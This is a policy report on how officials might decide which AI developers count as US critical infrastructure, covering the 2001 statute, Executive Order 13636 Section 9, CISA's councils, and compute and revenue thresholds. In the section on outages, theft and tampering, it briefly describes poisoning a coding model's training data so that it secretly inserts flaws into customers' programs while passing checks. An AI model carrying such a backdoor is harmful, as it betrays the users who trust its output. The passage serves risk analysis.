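# Criteria for deciding which AI developers count as critical infrastructure

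## What critical infrastructure means and what a test must decide

In United States law, critical infrastructure means the systems and assets on which the country's security, economy and public health depend, such as power grids, water works and payment networks. Private companies own much of it. The federal government sorts it into 16 sectors, assigns an agency to each, and works with the owners mostly through voluntary partnerships. During 2026, advocacy groups pressed the government to add artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals do not specify which developers the label would cover. A developer here is a company or other body that trains AI models, as distinct from one that only hosts them or builds products on them. Deciding which developers count requires a test, which could consider how much computing went into training, how big the company is, what its models can do, how many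 people use them, or how badly other sectors would fare without them.

### The statutory definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* (section 5195c of title 42), the term means "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or a combination of these.

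"Systems and assets" refers to things, not to the companies that own or run them. A power station is an asset and the grid is a system, while the utility is their owner. On the same reading, a data centre and a trained model are both assets, and the developer is whoever owns or runs them.

The definition can cover an AI model because it includes the words "whether physical or virtual." A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are a computer file, and whoever has that file can run the model. If the definition covered only physical things, one could argue that the building and the chips qualify but the file does not. The current wording does not exclude the file, but the file must still be vital to qualify.

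The phrase "so vital ... that" ties the label to consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) calls the wording "asset-centric and consequence oriented". On this reading, a developer's fame or market value counts only as evidence of what would happen if its systems failed. The standard is also national, but Congress set no numerical threshold for "debilitating", so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later had to set its own thresholds for one list of assets, based on deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and harm to national security. President Clinton's 1998 directive had used a narrower definition, which covered systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government".

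The phrase "incapacity or destruction" describes something that stops working, as in a blackout, but it poorly describes some of the things that can go wrong with an AI model.

The same section of the code also states a policy that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful. If one company runs a model centrally for customers across the country, an outage may well be brief, but it may not be geographically limited.

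### Sectors, companies and assets

Officials can apply the label "critical infrastructure" to a whole sector, a company, or a particular system or asset. Much of the disagreement about whether AI qualifies comes from people talking about different levels.

A sector is a category of activity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, has proposed four conditions for recognising one. Its members must provide common functions to the economy, government or society; disruption must be debilitating; existing rules and institutions must be inadequate to manage the risks; and the sector must be one that would benefit from the coordination that the label brings. Only the second condition concerns harm, and none of the four helps to identify individual companies.

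This is why naming a sector does not settle who is in it. Information technology is already a critical sector, and an AI developer is ordinarily understood to be an information technology business, so every developer in the country has arguably been in a critical sector for years, but very little follows from that. When CISA drafted a rule in 2024 on which companies must report cyber incidents, it started from the sectors and then had to add either a minimum number of employees or amount of revenue, or criteria specific to the sector. Companies would work out for themselves which sector they belong to. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the draft rule could cover a company that operates nothing meeting the 2001 definition. Officials also identify individual entities rather than whole sectors in the confidential Section 9 list they compile under Executive Order 13636.

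The history of listing critical assets is not encouraging. DHS began a national database with 160 key assets in 2003. After it asked the states for nominations, the total reached 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one. Congress then ordered a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. By May 2021 that list had 1,404 entries, of which DHS ranked 88 in the top tier. A list of AI assets would raise the same counting problem as the transit systems, because a developer may run a dozen versions of a model at once, and whoever compiles the list would have to decide whether to count them as one asset or twelve.

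### Where the debate stands in December 2026

There are still 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and none is for AI. The government last examined the list before President Biden's April 2024 memorandum. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a council of 30 departments and agencies considered new sectors and agreed on its recommendations, which went to the President in late 2023. The Trump administration is now reviewing that memorandum. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in July 2026 that CISA could not develop new risk assessments for the sectors until the review ends, and gave 31 March 2027 as the estimated date for completing the work.

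*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the fullest case for a new sector. ARI wants the President to designate AI as a sector, which would include any organisation, industry, facility or technology whose "primary purpose" is to build, train, deploy or run AI systems. The sector would have four parts: model development, including the weights; the data centres and hardware that run AI; chip design and manufacture; and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It would also include power lines and communications links built specifically for AI.

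ARI's primary-purpose definition would include a two-person start-up that trains small models. It would arguably exclude a company that earns its money from advertising and also trains one of the world's best models, unless the company's AI division is treated as the organisation. ARI may not intend either result, since it also describes the sector by function. But it doesn't give a rule for deciding which companies belong. In its account, the designation would come first and allow the government to define which entities make up the sector.

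In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, two former officials predict that the critical infrastructure label will be applied to AI in some form. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, to receive it eventually. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks that at the very least frontier models will, under a new sector or an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then existing. Kolasky is talking about companies and Hayden about models, and the difference matters because a company with a frontier model can also have many less capable ones.

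Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, instead wants the agency to shift its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He regards AI as derived from infrastructure, and the data centres and communications behind it as "probably critical". On that view, a developer that rents all its computing would own no critical infrastructure, however much depended on its models.

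An AI developer might be able to get a seat on the government's infrastructure councils without the creation of a new sector. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils through which companies advise the government on infrastructure security. Hayden told CyberScoop that it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. A former CISA employee, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, describes the power more narrowly: the director approves or removes members of the sector councils. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reports that membership can extend to entities in emerging industries. But a seat gives access to meetings, and CISA can grant one without anyone finding that the company's failure would be debilitating.

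Which agency would oversee an AI sector is also unsettled. ARI proposes CISA, and Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over the role, with the Commerce and Treasury departments already prominent in AI policy. Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House group on AI security did not include CISA.

Analysts at George Mason University's Mercatus Center argue that officials can already classify nearly anything as critical infrastructure and that the framework is unfit for regulating AI. The example of petting zoos supports the first claim. Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, published in The American Prospect, that the label would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information on US citizens. Boguslaw's sources expect it to be used largely to increase surveillance of people who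 criticise AI.

### Loss of service, theft and tampering

Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access, so customers send in text and receive answers without holding the model. This arrangement can be compromised in three ways, and people who call a developer "critical" often don't say which one they mean.

Loss of service means the model becomes unavailable. Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres within the past year, and CyberScoop cites these attacks among strikes that disrupted internet services. A strike on the sites that run a widely used model would similarly cut off its customers.

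Theft means that someone copies the weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation give Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, as an example of a model that foreign adversaries would want. With a copy, an intelligence service could look for holes in the software of hospitals and utilities on its own machines, with nobody at Anthropic able to watch or refuse. Anthropic's customers would notice nothing. (An adversary can also approximate a model by distillation, that is, by training another model on its answers. This leaves the weights where they are, so guarding the weights does not prevent it.)

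Tampering means someone secretly alters the model. For example, an attacker who poisons a coding model's training data might get the model to write hidden flaws into customers' programs while still passing ordinary checks. Tampering is hard to notice because the service keeps running.

Of these, only loss of service fits the statute's phrase "incapacity or destruction" comfortably. A stolen model still works for its owner. If the thief uses it to disable a power grid, the result is debilitating, but the system that suffers incapacity is the grid, which is already on the list. Tampering fits the statute better than theft does, but less well than loss of service. It is closer to the formula that CISA adopted for its 55 "national critical functions", activities such as supplying electricity whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. The Congressional Research Service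 notes that this formula closely echoes the statute, but the word "corruption" is an addition, and it matters for AI. Anyone who wants the label to cover theft needs either a generous reading of the 2001 text or some other legal basis.

The three forms also matter for different developers. If a company with a mediocre model supplies the software that hundreds of hospitals use to dispatch ambulances, an outage could kill people, but a thief would gain almost nothing that isn't available elsewhere. If a small laboratory has trained the world's best model for breaking into networks and released it to no one, theft might be a disaster, but the public wouldn't notice if the laboratory shut down for a month. Theft doesn't matter for a developer that has published its weights, because anyone can already download them. The risk from tampering depends on how much work passes through a model and how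 little of it anyone checks, so the worrying case could be a coding assistant of middling ability with many corporate customers.

It also matters where a model is used. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a bank, where a failing model might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system might cut off power or water. The same company could be the developer in both cases.

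Whether a developer is critical depends on whether the compromise in question is an outage, theft or tampering. A single list of every developer for which any of the three would be catastrophic is defensible, but it groups together companies that need quite different protection. Spare capacity protects against an outage, locked-down servers against theft, and checks on training data and finished models against tampering.

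### Five questions for any test

A proposed test should track the harm, but hardly any test measures consequences directly. CISA justified the size threshold in its draft reporting rule by saying that attackers are more likely to target larger companies and that the consequences are likely to be worse. That reasoning is reasonable for pipelines, but a small laboratory with a network-breaking model would fall below the threshold.

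A test must also rely on something the government can measure. When DHS asked states to nominate assets, several replied that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure, even though the assets were dams and power plants, which engineers have understood for a century. Estimating the effects of losing an AI model is surely harder. Revenue is easy to look up but is a much weaker indicator of harm, and much of the argument over tests is about whether to favor ease of measurement or a closer link to harm.

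A test can also become outdated. According to ARI, AI models were finding serious vulnerabilities only in the single and double digits one year before Mythos found thousands. If officials had set a capability threshold in 2025 to identify only exceptional models, it might now cover many ordinary ones, and an annual review could be too slow to correct it.

Whether developers would game a test depends partly on the benefits and duties that come with the label. Hayden and others describe free incident response, security software and threat intelligence, which a developer might want. Reporting duties and outside scrutiny would give it a reason to avoid the label. If the test depends on a number that the developer controls or reports itself, the developer can change that number for either reason.

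Last, the test's designers must weigh the harm of listing a developer whose compromise would not be catastrophic (a wrong inclusion) against the harm of leaving out one whose compromise would be (a wrong omission). The early asset database seems to have contained both errors, since the DHS inspector general found entries that plainly didn't belong and no assurance that the truly critical assets were there. Wrong inclusions take up officials' attention, may burden small companies needlessly and, if Boguslaw's sources are right, also reduce the public's privacy. The harm from a wrong omission depends on the kind of compromise. A developer can usually restore a service after an outage, though perhaps not soon enough for the people who relied on it. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so where theft is the concern, there is a fair case for tolerating several wrong inclusions to avoid a single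 wrong omission.

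## How Section 9 of Executive Order 13636 lists individual companies

President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013, after Congress had failed to pass cybersecurity legislation. Section 9 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to list the critical infrastructure at greatest risk from a cyber incident and to notify its owners. This is the closest existing procedure for naming AI developers individually, but it may exclude most of them because it bars the Secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services.

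### A higher bar than "debilitating"

*Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013), the text of the order, repeats the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. The Section 9 list covers only the part of that infrastructure where a cybersecurity incident could plausibly have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security.

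"Catastrophic" is worse than "debilitating", but the order defines neither word. Careful officials could disagree about whether a three-day outage of a large payment network would be catastrophic or only debilitating. DHS set numerical thresholds for its classified asset list, but Section 9 contains none and leaves the Secretary to choose them.

In other respects the order's test is easier to meet than the statute's. A regional catastrophe is enough, so a failure that crippled the hospitals of one metropolitan area could qualify. The phrase "could reasonably result" also requires only a plausible chain of events, not a likely one. But the cause has to be a cybersecurity incident. A drone strike on a data centre would not count, though a hacker may well be able to disable the same data centre.

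Section 9's own test omits the words "incapacity or destruction", which fit the theft of a model badly. It covers cybersecurity incidents, which include copying a developer's weights over the network or secretly altering them, so it suits theft better. However, Section 9 selects from critical infrastructure as the order defines it, so a system has to meet the old definition first. A small laboratory with an unreleased model for breaking into networks would have difficulty meeting it. Theft of the model's weights could reasonably lead to a catastrophe, but it is hard to call the laboratory's systems vital when nobody would miss them. Officials could argue that losing the model would itself damage national security, perhaps because government defenders had come to rely on it, but that argument would be weak for a model that nobody outside the laboratory uses.

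### Getting onto the list and off it

The order gave the Secretary 150 days, until 12 July 2013, to produce the first list. Before deciding which companies to list, the Secretary must consult the government's infrastructure advisory council, the industry councils for each sector, owners and operators, the federal agencies responsible for each sector, independent regulators, state and local governments, universities and outside experts. The sector agencies have a larger role than the others because the Secretary must draw on their expertise and they must provide the necessary information. Other interested parties may submit information through a process the Secretary sets up.

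The Secretary must then apply "consistent, objective criteria". Presumably "consistent" means that the same standard applies to a dam and a bank, and "objective" means that two officials applying it would reach the same answer. The order does not say what the criteria are or require anyone to publish them. The Secretary sends the list to the President through two White House assistants and must review and update it every year.

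The Secretary must confidentially notify owners and operators that they are listed and give them the basis for the decision. They can submit information and ask for reconsideration, which is a decent safeguard against wrong inclusion. The order has no equivalent safeguard against wrong omission. A company that thinks it belongs on the list can submit information like any other interested party, but it has no decision to contest. Neither listed nor omitted companies can sue on the basis of the order, because under a closing provision it creates no enforceable rights.

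Keeping the list confidential avoids showing attackers which companies to target. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the list for the kind of error that the DHS inspector general found in the early asset database, and a developer's customers might not know that the government believes its failure would be catastrophic.

### What changes for a listed company

Listing by itself imposes no security duty. Under Section 12, the order gives agencies no more power to regulate the security of critical infrastructure than existing law provides. Listed companies receive some help and a good deal of attention.

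The clearest benefit of being listed is priority for security clearances, which let a company's staff see classified warnings about threats. The Congressional Research Service's report on the 2013 order says the FBI apparently used its provision on faster clearances to talk to several banks during a cyberattack that spring. Faster clearances could also help an AI developer that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal from.

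Each year the sector agencies report to the President on how far the listed owners are taking part in a voluntary programme that encourages companies to adopt the cybersecurity framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory. The order also told regulators to consider the Section 9 list when judging whether their existing rules were strong enough, and to propose action if they were not.

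Agencies have largely finished the work that second provision required. Regulators had to report within 90 days of the preliminary framework and propose changes within 90 days of the final one, which NIST released in February 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, the assessments focused on three agencies (DHS, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services), and the administration concluded that existing rules and voluntary partnerships could together manage the risk. Under the order's timetable, listing an AI developer in 2027 would not start a new round of reviews. It is also less clear which regulator would review an AI developer than which would review a bank or a power company.

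The order could also affect lawsuits, though less directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that people suing over a cyber incident may use recommendations or risk assessments published under the order as evidence of how much care a company should have taken. The order does not protect companies from such claims, and the President probably could not have provided that protection without Congress. It is unclear how much a confidential listing would help a plaintiff, who would first have to find out about it.

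A developer therefore has less reason to fight a Section 9 listing than to fight a licensing regime. It also has less reason to seek a listing than Hayden's account of free services under a sector designation might suggest. These weaker incentives should limit attempts to game the criteria, but they also make the list a poor tool for getting developers to secure their model weights.

### The exclusion for information technology

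Section 9 bars the Secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". The order has a section of definitions, but it defines neither phrase. The Congressional Research Service repeats the exclusion almost word for word in its account of the order and does not interpret it.

On a broad reading, the exclusion covers nearly everything an AI developer sells. A chatbot that the public uses on phones is clearly a consumer information technology service. Businesses often reach a model through a programming interface, which lets their own software send it requests and receive answers, and that offering can reasonably be called a commercial information technology product. This reading would also give the exclusion a sensible purpose. Hospitals and banks run on software from a modest number of suppliers, and without some limit the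 Secretary could list any supplier whose products had become popular enough, even though the infrastructure in question is the hospital or bank.

On the narrow reading, the sentence only forbids the Secretary from identifying products and services. It does not mention companies or the systems they use to make what they sell. An electricity company also sells a product, but the Secretary would identify its power station or control room. Similarly, the Secretary could identify the servers that run a chatbot, or the model's weights, which most developers of frontier models never sell, instead of the chatbot itself.

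Every online service consists of computers with software on them. If the Secretary may list the computers, as the narrow reading allows, a ban on listing the service achieves almost nothing. Lawyers normally assume that a drafter put a sentence in for a reason, which counts against this reading. A defender could reply that the ban still protects software that customers install on their own machines, because the seller then has no central system to list. That explains why the sentence covers products, but not why it covers consumer services, many of which already ran on the provider's servers in 2013.

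Both readings are probably wrong as they stand. The order excludes commercial products and consumer services, but it does not mention commercial services. A developer that runs a model on its own servers for utilities and hospitals is arguably selling a commercial service, which neither exclusion covers. Systems that serve only a consumer chatbot appear to be excluded. If the same servers support both uses, it seems reasonable to let the Secretary identify them because of the business customers, though a developer's lawyers would certainly disagree.

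The answer also depends on the kind of compromise. When someone steals weights from a developer's servers, the harm does not pass through anything the developer sells, so a rule about products and services gives little reason to exempt the developer. A laboratory with an unreleased model would still have to meet the statutory definition. An outage does its harm through the service, so the argument about consumer and commercial customers applies again. Tampering is the hardest case for listing the developer, because the damage comes from the altered model, and a hosted model most resembles a product when customers are using it.

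DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk* (2018), the public summary of a report on how to help listed companies, offers weak evidence about official thinking. It recommends a separate initiative to counter supply chain weaknesses and reduce "vendor risk". That suggests DHS thought of technology vendors mainly as a hazard for listed companies and less as candidates for listing, but this is only one recommendation, and the summary does not discuss the exclusion. A President could remove the exclusion with another executive order, without going to Congress.

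### The record since 2013

President Trump commissioned the 2018 report in Executive Order 13800, which told DHS to find out what powers and services the government could use to support the listed companies. DHS held sessions with the companies and based its recommendations on what they and government partners said. Many of the powers and services that agencies identified were already in use for ordinary cybersecurity problems. The summary recommends a dedicated DHS office for these companies. It also recommends better access to classified information, which suggests that five years of priority for clearances had not given the companies enough access.

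The summary gives no count of the entities on the list. It describes the method only as "risk-based", the order's own phrase, and recommends revisiting it to explore "a more functions-based approach". Under such an approach, officials start from an activity the country needs, such as settling payments between banks, and identify the organisations that carry it out. The alternative is to start from known companies or facilities and ask how bad it would be to lose each one. For AI, the two approaches could produce very different lists. Officials who start from well-known developers will find the makers of famous chatbots, but they could miss a firm of 80 people whose model sorts emergency calls for half the counties in a state. They might find that firm if they started from ambulance dispatch.

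The best outside evidence on federal priority lists concerns the separate classified asset list. GAO found in 2013 that DHS had improved its methods but kept changing the reporting format and the criteria for nominating and judging assets. According to the Congressional Research Service, by April 2022 CISA itself and other users were telling GAO that the results "were of little use". The same department compiled the Section 9 list against nearly the same standard, so that list may have the same faults, though this evidence doesn't show that it does.

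President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024 extended the Section 9 idea. It told CISA's director to identify "systemically important entities", meaning organisations that own, operate or otherwise control critical infrastructure that is prioritised because its "disruption or malfunction" could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm. An AI developer would fit this definition more easily than it fits Section 9, because the definition applies directly to organisations, has no exception for information technology and does not require a cyber incident. "Malfunction" also covers a model that keeps running after someone has tampered with it. The definition is stricter in one respect, since a purely regional disaster would not be enough.

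Like the 2013 order, the memorandum did not prescribe a method. According to the Congressional Research Service, it left the method to federal agencies, with help from outside bodies where appropriate. The resulting list was meant to guide federal priorities, including "adequate risk management requirements", so it came closer to imposing obligations than Section 9 does. The Trump administration is now reviewing the memorandum, so the list's future is uncertain.

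### Ranking assets in 2026

In June 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cited Section 9 as an example of a concept that had not worked well. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), he describes officials congratulating a company on being "a Section 9 entity" and doing nothing more. He would rather tell the company which function makes it critical, then discuss which assets support that function and how to make them measurably more resilient. At a large bank, for example, the process behind the bulk payment system matters far more than the branch two blocks away. He does not say whether CISA still updates the Section 9 list each year, as the order requires.

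The complaint seems fair, but it applies more to how officials have used Section 9 than to what the section says. The order tells the Secretary to identify infrastructure, which means systems and assets, and to give owners the basis for the decision. DHS came to use the phrase "Section 9 entities", which appears throughout the 2018 summary. If officials followed the text closely, they would already be having something like the conversation Andersen wants.

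His approach suits AI developers quite well. A single developer may run a coding assistant for thousands of companies, an image generator and a dozen retired models that a few customers still use. Listing the company doesn't show which of these to protect. An assessment of its assets might identify the servers that handle requests from utilities and the storage that holds the weights of the most capable model, and leave out the image generator.

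CISA has nevertheless continued to choose companies. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported on 17 November that the agency had picked about 100 for talks about hardening their systems. According to Andersen, a government working group on homeland defence first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and military infrastructure. CISA then compared them with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign adversaries seemed to value, such as which networks they had infiltrated in advance and what research they were funding. CISA chose the companies that appeared on both lists for the first talks.

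This is the most concrete public description of how the government now selects individual companies, and it's a useful model for AI. Requiring a company to pass both filters keeps the list short and reduces wrong inclusions. But it also excludes vital companies that adversaries have not yet shown interest in, and companies whose technology adversaries want but that nothing essential depends on. AI developers could easily fall into the second group. Intelligence going back to 2020 or 2021 also covers a period when few essential services used large AI models, so officials who gave every year equal weight would understate how much attackers want these models now.

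The 100 companies are only a starting point. Andersen told Starks that if CISA judged a port to be especially important, it would talk to the port's operator and then to the port's energy and telecommunications suppliers. A developer whose model scheduled the port's cranes could be included in the same way, even if it was on neither original list. According to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), CISA's October 2026 strategic plan also gives special attention to dependence on outside suppliers, but it mentions AI only briefly. That fits Andersen's view of AI as derived from infrastructure.

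### ANCHOR-CI and the claim that CISA can add companies

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council is first on the order's list of bodies to consult, but the Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. DHS did not announce its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, until the start of July 2026, so for more than a year the Secretary could not have followed Section 9 to the letter. ANCHOR-CI can probably take over the role, because the order defines the old council by its purpose and its legal basis, section 451 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. CISA's announcement, in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, relies on the same provision under its original number, section 871 of the Homeland Security Act.

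Hayden's claim that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add companies to sectors goes further than accounts of the Federal Register notice that set it up. According to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), the notice describes an advisory body whose councils give recommendations to the Secretary through CISA's director. Smart Cities Dive reports that CISA approves proposed council members and appoints others as it sees fit. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, adds that sector agencies can recommend members but the director has the final say. Under the old system, industries chose their own representatives. None of these accounts mentions a power to declare that a company is, or owns, critical infrastructure.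 Hayden may have meant only that the director can give a company a seat on a sector's council, in which case he would be right.

The criteria for a council seat are also quite different from those for a Section 9 listing. Smart Cities Dive reports that DHS wants each council to represent a cross-section of its community, with members of different sizes and from different places. A small start-up in a rural state might therefore earn a seat even though its failure would harm hardly anyone.

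AI developers may fit better in the new industry councils than in the sector councils. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms have long served several sectors without fitting properly into any of them, and these councils are for such industries. A developer with a seat could advise on which companies belong on the Section 9 list, including its competitors. FDD wants CISA to publish clear eligibility rules and explain its membership decisions. Such rules could show which AI companies CISA considers part of the infrastructure community, but not which ones it thinks would be dangerous to lose.

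### What each step would require for an AI developer

Officials would first have to decide what to identify. For a frontier developer, the candidates include the stored weights, the servers that answer customers' requests and the systems used for training. A developer that rents its computing owns the weights and operates the model, but doesn't own the building or the cloud company's chips. Section 9 uses the phrase "owners and operators", so both companies might receive a notice for the same system, and each would control only some of the protections the system needs.

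They would then need to identify a specific incident and a believable path from it to catastrophe. For an outage, they would have to know which essential services use the model, what they use it for, and how long they could manage without it. The developer may not know this, because it sees customers' requests but not what they do with the answers. For theft, they would need a reliable assessment of what someone hostile could do with the model. For tampering, they would need to know how much of the model's output affects pumps, payments or patients before a person checks it.

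The requirement to apply criteria consistently could make it difficult to add only a few AI developers to the list. When a dam's control system fails, few steps separate the failure from the deaths. For a stolen model to cause deaths, the thief has to copy the weights, assemble the hardware to run them, find flaws that defenders haven't fixed, and use those flaws successfully against something like a power grid. The phrase "could reasonably result" might cover that many steps. But if the Secretary accepts that many for an AI developer, consistent criteria would require accepting as many for companies that make powerful hacking tools or hold large stores of undisclosed software flaws. That may be the right result, but the list would be longer than people proposing to add a handful of AI laboratories have in mind.

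Before the department could notify a company, its lawyers would have to take a position on the information technology exclusion, or the President would have to amend it. Consultation would be easier because CISA is already the responsible agency for the information technology sector, although it would need help from people who can test models. If the listing were based on a classified judgement about a model's abilities, the Secretary could explain it in full only to company staff with clearances, and a young company might have none. The order gives listed infrastructure priority for clearances, but that would help only after the listing.

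A developer that asked for reconsideration would have some good arguments, but each would address only one kind of compromise. It could show that customers would switch to a rival within hours, which weakens the case based on outages but not the one based on theft. It could also show that an equally capable model is free to download, so a thief would gain little, but an outage could still stop software that a hospital relies on.

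The annual review would work badly if the Secretary identified models by name, because a developer may replace its best model several times between reviews. An entry would work better if it described a role, such as the systems on which the developer stores and runs its most capable model, because it would then carry over to each new model. Officials would still have to check every year whether the current model was dangerous enough, or important enough to its customers, to justify the entry.

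## Training compute, spending and revenue thresholds

Legislators have mostly used numerical thresholds to define which AI developers a law covers. The threshold is usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Three states combine it with the developer's revenue, and a 2025 proposal would use the developer's research spending instead. None of these laws concerns critical infrastructure. But Section 9 requires objective criteria without supplying any, so officials compiling a list would have good reason to borrow a threshold that lawyers already know how to apply.

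### How to estimate training compute

Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's parameters, another name for its weights. For each token, the computer first makes a forward pass to predict the next token. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly

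C ≈ 6 × N × D

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. (FLOP per second, which sounds almost the same, measures the speed of a chip.)

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and less than half the 10^26 that US states use. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of parameters in use, but a developer might announce only the total.

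Many developers publish neither their training compute nor their spending. An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP. Renting them for that month at $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $140 million.

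When the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is decent accuracy for a research database, but an error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The method estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

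### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the American threshold by requiring companies to report to the Commerce Department if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report who possessed the weights and how they protected them, which would help officials assess the risk of theft. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California chose the same 10^26 threshold, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

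The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold but treats it only as a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including the number of users, and can change the threshold itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers of designated models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

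California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses a fixed compute threshold rather than a presumption that developers can rebut. AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A model that meets this definition remains a frontier model in law even if others far surpass it. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing, so the law can apply from the first day of a training run.

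The stricter duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it how they secure unreleased weights.

New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definitions as California's law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 had a similar compute threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, it also set a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered models made by distillation. Amendments in March 2026 removed both. They also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The current text, New York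 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

Illinois adopted the same two tests in a law that takes effect on the same day. The law also requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Congress could override all three state laws. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026). The Center for Data Innovation describes what appears to be the same bipartisan draft, which would also add a federal definition of the most capable models.

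California's definitions may not last long either. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, with a preference for definitions that are simple, usable by developers before training begins, and verifiable by outsiders. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation with this annual report, so only the Legislature can change the numbers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still treated the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question in November.

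### How many models and developers exceed the lines

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. The 33 models came from 12 developers, seven of them American. The others included the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The United States has little apparent reason to regard Aramco's model as vital to it.

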